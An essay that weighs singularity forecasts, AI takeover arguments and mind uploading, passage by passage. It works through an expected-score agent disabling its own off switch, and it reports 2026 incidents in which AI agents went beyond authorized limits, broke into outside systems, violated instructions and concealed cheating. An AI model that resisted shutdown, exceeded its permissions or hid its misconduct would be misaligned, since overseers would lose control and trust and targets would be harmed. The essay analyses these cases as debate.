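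Von Foerster and his colleagues had misjudged the cause of population growth. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boomed mainly because more children survived, thanks to better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs. Death rates can only fall so far. Once most children survive, families tend to have fewer, and women's education and access to contraception pushed births down further. The global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. Better cooperation may well have helped people to stay alive, as the paper assumed, but people who live longer do not necessarily have more children, a gap in the feedback loop that the curve's fit couldn't reveal.

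Birchenall also points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the population trends that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's numbers by the year 1000. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used newer estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found more evidence that the two thousand years were not a single trend. A hyperbola fits the estimates from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

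Yakovenko also suggests an easy test. On an ordinary graph, a hyperbola and a fast exponential look alike. If we plot 1 divided by the population instead, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that slopes down to zero, and any departure from it stands out. After 2000, the points bend away from the line. To describe the bend he changes the formula to approximately

N = 2.63 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ √((2030 − t)<sup>2</sup> + 32<sup>2</sup>)

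The added 32<sup>2</sup> keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so the population peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 and then declines. This curve fits the recent past well, but the earlier formula also fit the data of its time. Extended to 2092, the new curve gives fewer than 4 billion people. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which uses fertility, mortality and migration in individual countries, projects a peak of 10.6 billion that year. Popular Science's figure of about 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's peak, though he used a World Bank series that is a little lower than other counts.

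### Today's curves

METR's time horizon is now the curve people cite most often in arguments about AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

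METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are close to four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, but not until about March 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

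The doubling time of METR's horizon has shortened, as believers in an explosion would expect. But in von Foerster's formula, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. METR's horizon doubled about eight times between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, while the doubling time roughly halved only once over the whole record. That could be mild acceleration or a single change of pace, perhaps due to training on tasks with checkable results.

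METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks, so the measure is weakest in the range of most interest. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most uses, and the horizon for 80 percent success is much shorter. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas a month of someone's job includes working out what needs to be done.

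The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of task length. The best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Epoch found that it rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Since then it has risen almost in a straight line. The acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic is not obvious in this public series.

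However, a straight line on this index would be an exponential curve on a graph of equivalent training compute, because the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used treats 15 points as equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. Neither graph shows a date at which anything changes. To predict one, a forecaster has to decide which score would allow AI to take over its own development, and nobody has established that.

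### Today's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, does try to derive dates from curves. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The scenario described how events might go and was not a median forecast. In one version of the model behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, as with von Foerster's formula. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months. The group's April 2026 update put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, but the measurements can't yet show whether later doublings will keep getting shorter by 10 percent, by 1 percent or not at all.

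Other forecasters rely more on judgement. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asks about two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" kind must pass a set of tests that includes conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. The stronger kind must also pass a longer Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, which requires a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts along with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given odds on something closer to Minsky's story.

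| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

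Each of these events could happen without change becoming too fast for people to foresee or direct, so none of them is the singularity. Much of the spread in predicted dates also comes from how the events are defined. A model could design its successor but be unable to assemble a toy car, or it could do both and still be worse at legal work than a very good lawyer.

The dates in the last two rows are conditional and would be later without the condition. The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Half of that is a 40 percent chance by 2050, though this is approximate because medians from a group do not combine exactly. However, the institute says that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

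Armstrong and Sotala's pattern of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead still fits the institute's panel fairly well. It does not fit Clark or Metaculus, whose dates are close enough to check soon. Those dates are more useful as predictions for that reason, though Clark's company has a commercial interest in people believing that its products are about to become that powerful.

### Claims that it has already started

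Some people have stopped giving dates. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. By the usual account, a traveller who crosses one need not notice anything unusual, so the claim is very hard to test. Altman also called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. This claim is more modest and fits the evidence, since AI helps to build AI but people still direct the work.

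Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said much the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He drew a different conclusion, that AI companies and governments should coordinate the pace of progress. If they still can, the singularity, in the sense of change that nobody can direct, has not happened.

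A paper published the same month has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. METR's slower doubling time gives roughly the same date for a one-month task, and its faster ones give slightly earlier dates. Most such extrapolations start from the same few measurements, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. It still matters that prominent academics and people inside rival companies signed the same cautious sentence.

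Most of those who replied dispute that the present trend leads there at all. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. LeCun could still be right even if the acceleration at Anthropic continued for a while, because a method can improve quickly and still have a limit. But nobody can test his claim until he says where that limit is.

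Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the best-known sceptic to have changed his mind. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil and Moravec among the speakers. He found their ideas a strange mixture of sense and nonsense, and thought machines were probably hundreds of years from rivalling human minds. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that recent language models had overturned this belief, that the change was traumatic, and that machines might soon far surpass humans. He gave no new curve or calculation, so his change of mind mostly shows how much the models surprised someone who had thought about minds for fifty years. That same summer, he complained in The Atlantic that when GPT-4 was asked to explain in his voice why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the result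 sounded nothing like him.

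## Whether faster improvement would lead to a takeover

Machines could far surpass people, as Hofstadter now thinks they may, and still not take control of anything. Minsky's story goes directly from rapid improvement to robots that rule the Earth. An argument for that outcome needs three more premises:

1. One system, or one group of systems that act together, gets far ahead of everyone else.
2. It has goals that conflict with ours.
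3. It can turn its intelligence into power before people stop it.

Bostrom made the fullest case for all three in *Superintelligence*. He thought that whether one system gets far ahead depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that transition took only days, a project a few months ahead of its rivals would finish before they began. It would then have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side.

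His case for conflicting goals uses two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence means that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and stopping anyone from changing the goal. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to take resources that people need. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky, who compares us to ants, as saying that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants.

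Bostrom listed six abilities that would help a system gain power: self-improvement, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. He argued that a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five, and that it might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a recent book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but objects that the book leaves its other premises implicit and hardly defends them. Those premises need defending because the argument fails if any of them is false. If each of Bostrom's three premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be 51 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 12.5 percent.

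Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. It also quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls such figures prophecies because they depend on untestable assumptions about future events. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to estimates near zero. Extinction also differs from takeover, since machines could run human affairs without killing anyone.

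### One system or many

The economist Robin Hanson disputed that there would be a single winner in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with the right design might build a system that improved itself so fast that the rest of the world hardly mattered. Hanson replied that progress mostly consists of many small improvements, which thousands of organizations make, sell and copy from one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither gave one farm or factory control of the whole economy. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems with different designs might be unable to use each other's knowledge, just as humans never shared the advantages of their brains with chimpanzees.

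How much a head start is worth depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another on the same path. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable. In hyperbolic growth of the kind von Foerster used, where capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the formula reaches infinity, the gap keeps widening:

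| Time the leader has left | Time the follower has left | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 30 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 months | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 weeks | 27 |

A six-month lead is therefore unremarkable until shortly before the end, and it becomes overwhelming only if growth is hyperbolic and stays that way. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

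So far, followers have learned a great deal. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, traces the present boom to a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers. It described the Transformer, which rival companies then used to build their own models. This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a breakthrough by one small team. But companies can stop publishing, and Anthropic has already kept the details of its recent speedup secret. If the leading company also keeps its best models for its own research, its lead could grow without outsiders knowing.

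Even if Hanson is right that no single AI system would get ahead of the others, people could still lose control if many competing systems came to run most companies and armies.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, groups Hanson with the psychologist Steven Pinker as a fellow sceptic, but Pinker objects mainly to the premise about goals. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that the fear of takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. People combine reasoning with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, he argues, but an engineer who designs a clever machine need not include that drive.

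Bostrom would agree with nearly all of this, because the claim that goals are separate from intelligence is almost exactly his orthogonality thesis. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* reply that Pinker has overlooked instrumental convergence, which does not require a desire to dominate.

Suppose, for example, that an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It scores 1 for finishing its job, and there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. This is true whatever the job is, and whether or not the agent has any feelings about survival. The designers can subtract a penalty for touching the switch, which must be above 0.2 if they always notice, or above 0.8 if they notice only one time in four.

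Real models do not maximise a goal so consistently, and training may make them reliably stop when told. Whether it does depends on their training and supervision, so Pinker's point about evolution can't settle the question.

Pinker also argues that scenarios in which a machine does terrible things by taking an instruction too literally are self-refuting, because a system clever enough to rearrange matter would be clever enough to work out what people meant. But by his own distinction, a system could know what people wanted and still pursue a different goal.

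Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, argues that we should not assume an intelligent machine will want to improve itself or conquer the galaxy. It gives as an example his most brilliant roommate, who spent his days lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski also suspects that complex minds have complex motives, and that a real paperclip maximizer might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. Either is possible, but developers train agents to finish difficult tasks and replace the ones that don't, so they would not keep an AI system with the roommate's habits for long.

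Pinker's remaining argument rests on the safety culture of rich societies. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and on the road have fallen by more than 95 percent since the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. He finds it absurd to think that the same societies would hand control of the physical world to untested machines. Safety did improve, but people compiled those statistics after the accidents, and this method is less useful against a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

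According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admitted in an open letter in September 2026 that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, and worries more about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents. His remedy, careful safety engineering with independent oversight, is sensible but will protect people only if AI companies have a safety culture.

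### Whether thinking is enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputed the link between intelligence and power in a 2008 essay called "Thinkism", his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that somebody has to run experiments and wait for cells to age to find out how human cells age, and that a mind that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait. Pinker similarly argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which takes as long as the events being tested, so understanding doesn't grow at the pace of Moore's law.

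In a later post on his blog The Technium, Kelly listed five assumptions behind the takeover scenario: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that it will become general-purpose intelligence like ours, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that superintelligence could then solve most of our problems. He thought none of them had evidence to support it. Several are stronger than Bostrom needs. A takeover would require intelligence far enough above ours, not unlimited intelligence, and a system could dominate people without being able to solve most of their problems.

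Yudkowsky replies to the argument about experiments that people waste most of the information they get. In "That Alien Message", a story he also published in 2008, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. This is an assertion about an imaginary mind, and three frames of a falling apple are consistent with many possible laws of physics. A better reply is that taking power may require little new science. Running computer code produces a result in seconds, and people respond to persuasion or money within hours or days. Kelly's delays would protect us much less from a system that uses existing tools than from an unknown weapon that takes years to develop.

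Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives much power even over simpler minds. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that Einstein, who could use his arms, would have had to use force, which the cat might have resisted successfully. He also cites the Australian army, which sent soldiers with machine guns against crop-damaging emus in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

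Farmers later killed tens of thousands of emus for a bounty and put up fences to keep out the rest. People also decide where most cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. These examples are good evidence that a cleverer side can lose a particular encounter or take years to get its way, but poor evidence that it stays powerless when it can keep trying.

Cegłowski also argues that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we have no hope of writing a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. This is an objection to the proposed remedy, and someone worried about a takeover could use it too, because if a self-improving system does arrive, our habit of building things badly makes it more dangerous.

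Another question is whether a system that is good at research would also be good at strategy or persuasion. Chalmers left open how closely different abilities go together. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets. He compares it to denying that a cruise ship is bigger than a person because "big" has several meanings. As evidence, he cites a finding that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, from grammar to software engineering.

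Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. But the models in such comparisons improved mostly because developers trained bigger networks on more data of every kind, which would raise many scores together. A system that improved itself mainly by making training code faster might not improve as broadly. Benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether a system could hold on to power when people and other AI systems resist.

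Pinker's strongest point about a takeover is that without human cooperation, an AI system would be a brain in a vat, because people have to build its processors, supply its electricity and connect it to machines that can move things. This limits how sudden a takeover could be, but the limit weakens as people connect AI agents to factories, banks and computer networks. For ordinary commercial reasons, people may provide the cooperation an AI system would need long before anyone suspects a conflict.

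### Lanier on who is in charge

At the end of his manifesto, Lanier considered a scenario in which microscopic robots, or nanobots, take over. He thought three outcomes were the most likely. The nanobots might be everywhere but run old software, in which case, he wrote, we would at least get good video games. They might evolve as slowly as natural organisms and so do little for millions of years. Or they might soon do new things but depend on people. He concluded that people would be in control in all three cases, for better or for worse.

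Lanier's list leaves out nanobots that soon do new things and do not depend on people. He could omit them because he thought software would not improve enough, but trained neural networks have weakened that objection. Nanobots' dependence on people would also protect us less than he suggests, since a government depends on its taxpayers and still rules them.

Lanier's general principle is that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". He called treating technology as autonomous the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy. The principle is a good rule for assigning blame, because it prevents a company from blaming its product. But the people responsible may still be unable to control what happens, just as someone who starts a forest fire may be unable to put it out.

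Lanier's reading of the Turing test explains what he means by abdication. He pointed out that a machine may pass because the judge has become less intelligent, not because the machine has become more like a person, as people usually conclude. For example, Americans sometimes borrow money they don't need because a crude program will then give them a better credit rating, and so, as he put it, they make themselves stupid in order to make the software seem smart.

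This is a good reason to distrust conversation as a measure of intelligence, and counts against Kurzweil's use of the Turing test as a milestone. But it doesn't explain away every success, because lowering our expectations of a computer can't make a false proof valid or a slow program fast. The example is more worrying as a description of power. The rating program had no goals and very little intelligence, yet it changed how millions of people managed their money because banks relied on it. People could give up control in this way without an intelligence explosion, and Lanier would be right, under his rule, to say that they had done it themselves.

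Lanier accepts that people could do terrible harm with AI. In his 2014 essay, he imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out by terrorists or disaffected teenagers in one version and by an AI system in the other. He argued that it makes no difference who or what sends them, because the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. In his view, society would have to stop the drones from spreading in either case, and talk of autonomous algorithms distracts people from that political problem.

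Lanier is right that controls on drones would help whether a teenager or an AI system is directing them. But the AI system could be harder to stop than a teenager, whom police can arrest, because thousands of identical copies could keep running. A general-purpose agent's tools are also hard to restrict, since it may use the same browser and code editor for both useful and dangerous work. Anyone who wants the benefits therefore has to care what the software will do with those tools.

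### The singularity as a religion

In the same essay, Lanier expanded his comparison with the Rapture, arguing that technical people reject traditional religion and then recreate it. In his account, they expect an end of days, after which a supreme being runs the world and everyone else lives in awe of it. He thought this belief also served an elite, as belief in a god once served the priests who had people build pyramids, and he gave the unpaid translators as a modern example.

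Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and uses an example to explain why the resemblance matters. If strangers in robes came to your door and argued brilliantly that a UFO would arrive in two years, from the inside you could only assess their arguments, but from the outside you could notice the robes and remember that clever people can argue convincingly for false things.

This point has some merit, because a persuasive argument for a strange conclusion is weak evidence when persuasive arguments are easy to make. Suppose a listener would find an argument this convincing 90 percent of the time if its conclusion were true and 45 percent of the time if it were false. Being convinced should then only double the odds that the conclusion is true, for instance from 1:20 to 2:20.

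Where a belief comes from, or what it resembles, can't show that it is false. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares modern fears that technology will destroy civilization with Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, and finds similar effects on believers. It also says that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. The Christian movements mostly expected a permanent utopia, so the comparison fits Kurzweil's hopes better than Yudkowsky's fears.

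Cegłowski's own opening story supports looking at the details. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere by fusing nitrogen. The idea must have sounded like an end-times fantasy, but they understood the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to work out whether the reaction could sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody has comparable laws for AI, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

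The religious reading is most useful as a warning about how people behave. Cegłowski thinks that people who expect a machine to take over the world use this to justify trying to take it over first. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises AI companies for encouraging a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and journalists for then deferring to them about the danger. Lanier's worry about a priesthood still applies here, because who gets power and trust matters even if the prophecy is correct.

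### How each side reads the agents of 2026

On several occasions in 2026, AI developers' own agents reached outside computer systems without authorization. Both sides found confirmation in this.

Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s and now teaches at Stanford, wrote about one of these incidents in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for a test, and its system went beyond the intended limits. But it then finished its assigned task, reported the results and did nothing else. Kaplan concludes that computers have no goals except those people give them, so people are responsible if someone uses AI to do harm.

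In October, Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann that the idea of AI systems rising up to wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He does worry about more immediate dangers, such as cybersecurity threats. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says agents are different.

The L.A. Times article agrees with Kaplan about blame. It says that the systems were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and failed to watch closely. OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but the claim about control is harder to accept than the rest. As Singal points out, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done in July until the company they had attacked told it.

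Singal also explains why the absence of malice did not reassure worried people. They had always said that a machine could do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Kaplan's observation that the system was carrying out an assigned task therefore doesn't answer them, because the imaginary paperclip maximizer is doing the same. Kaplan would call the maximizer's behaviour a bug, which may be the right word, but a bug in a powerful enough system could still be a disaster.

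*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, takes a position in between. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still sees reason for concern because they violated instructions and covered up cheating. This reading seems the most accurate. The incidents support part of the premise about conflicting goals, because agents took unauthorized steps to do what they had been assigned. They are not evidence of a lasting wish for power, and they give little support to the other two premises. In the case Kaplan describes, the target detected the intrusion, both companies repaired the weaknesses, and no system ended up beyond anyone's control.

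A test with safeguards turned off differs from ordinary use, which is a reason not to generalize too far from its results. This difference is only partly reassuring, because developers will have to test more capable systems too.

If AI is a collaboration of humans, as Lanier still maintained in 2026, then an agent's break-in is something people did, and a developer cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted alone. This makes accountability simpler when one company built the agent, set the task and ran the test. A reader commenting on Kaplan's article raised a harder case, in which an army or police force uses AI. The engineers can say that they only built the system, the officials that they relied on its assessment, and the operators that they followed orders. Lanier's principle implies that some of these people are still responsible, but it gives no way to divide the responsibility among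 them.

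## Uploading minds to a computer network

The last of the story's four claims is that human minds could move into the global network and go on living there. Mind uploading would require a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain does. The person would also have to survive the move, and a working model would not show whether they had.

### From a brain to a program

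In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined uploading as an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that should behave exactly as that layer does. The patient can press a button to put the program in control for a moment and check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer.

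No existing instrument can scan living tissue like this. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described a route closer to what laboratories already do, although it destroys the brain:

1. Preserve. Chemicals fix the tissue so that its fine structure does not decay.
2. Scan. A machine cuts the brain into extremely thin slices, and a microscope photographs each one at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
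3. Interpret. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimates how each part behaves.
4. Simulate. A computer works out the state of every part at one moment, then the next, and so on.
5. Embody. The model receives signals from a simulated body or a robot and controls its movements.

The body and its surroundings would be easier to simulate than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulated body would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and that surroundings realistic enough to fool all the senses would need a few times that. But they warned that a newly started emulation might need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

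To emulate a brain, researchers would need a list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects the others, but they would not have to understand how it produces thoughts. This approach relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level the finer details stop mattering. A programmer can copy what an old computer chip does without modelling its electrons, because the chip's logic does not depend on what each electron does. Emulation is not feasible if brains have no such level.

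The roadmap describes eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected the right one to be among these three:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
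| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The figure for level 4 assumes about 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each updated a thousand times a second. The next, more detailed level needs 10,000 times as much computing, so nobody can say how much an upload needs without knowing which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers "quite debatable". They expected $1 million to buy enough processing for level 4 between 2019 and 2042, depending on which hardware trend continued. The 2019 date was far too early. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on the standard benchmark, and it cost about $600 million.

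### What researchers have mapped

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. They had traced the neurons through thousands of slices by hand, with coloured pens.

Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation to produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the real brain, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some of its responses to what it senses. Neither reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells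 it associates with harm.

The main reason is that researchers know how the worm's neurons are connected but know too little about how they behave. They can record about half of its neurons at once, and no one has recorded more than 90 percent in any animal. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, to measure the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. The worm's wiring has been studied more than any other animal's, so this result casts serious doubt on the hope of uploading a person from a map alone.

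Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting its errors still took 33 person-years.

In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model. Incoming signals raise or lower each model neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took the connections from the map and used a prediction of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

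This is good evidence that a wiring map contains a lot of information about how some circuits work. The model is still much simpler than a fly. Its connections never change, so it can't learn, and its neurons all follow the same simple rule. Flies with identical genes have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, and nobody has shown that the model reproduces the habits of the fly whose brain was mapped.

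The largest complete map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and was published by the MICrONS project in 2025. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up about 0.2 percent of the brain. Before preserving it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that researchers very rarely have both the structure and the activity of the same brain. Researchers have scanned a similar piece of human cortex, but have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

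Mapping is getting much cheaper. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the worm, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. For a whole mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for the imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. FlyWire's corrections took about 19 minutes per neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would take nearly 14 million person-years, so almost all of the work would have to be automated. Newer software has cut the main kinds of error at least tenfold.

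MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the final version of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, came out in January 2026. According to the accompanying summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, mapping may cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human connectome. The summary also estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, would cost a few hundred million dollars at most and could be achieved within the decade. The summary is partly an appeal for funding, but its claim that good experimental data are scarcer than computers or algorithms fits the experience with the worm.

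### What a wiring map leaves out

Neural circuits that look identical on a map showing only connections can compute different things. Suppose neuron C receives six synapses from neuron A and four from neuron B, and fires when its total input reaches 5. If every synapse adds 1, C fires whenever A does. If B's synapses subtract 1 instead, C fires only when A is active and B is not, because the two together give only 2. If every synapse adds only ½, C fires only when A and B are both active.

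Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes, which show few of the molecules needed to tell these cases apart. The missing details include receptors, ion channels, and many of the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A map also lacks the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken, and without them an uploaded person could not form new memories.

In small animals, direct measurement could fill some of the gaps. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, which is far too many to test. Only about 0.01 percent of the pairs, or about two million, have a synapse between them. Researchers would need to measure only those pairs if neurons without a synapse between them influence each other weakly, but the worm results suggest that this influence may not be weak. Present methods cannot make such measurements throughout a living human brain,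 so researchers would have to infer the behaviour of its neurons from their structure and chemistry.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether mind uploading would work. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but they did not agree on exactly which features matter. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory build a successful emulation from a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for the first emulations were around 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

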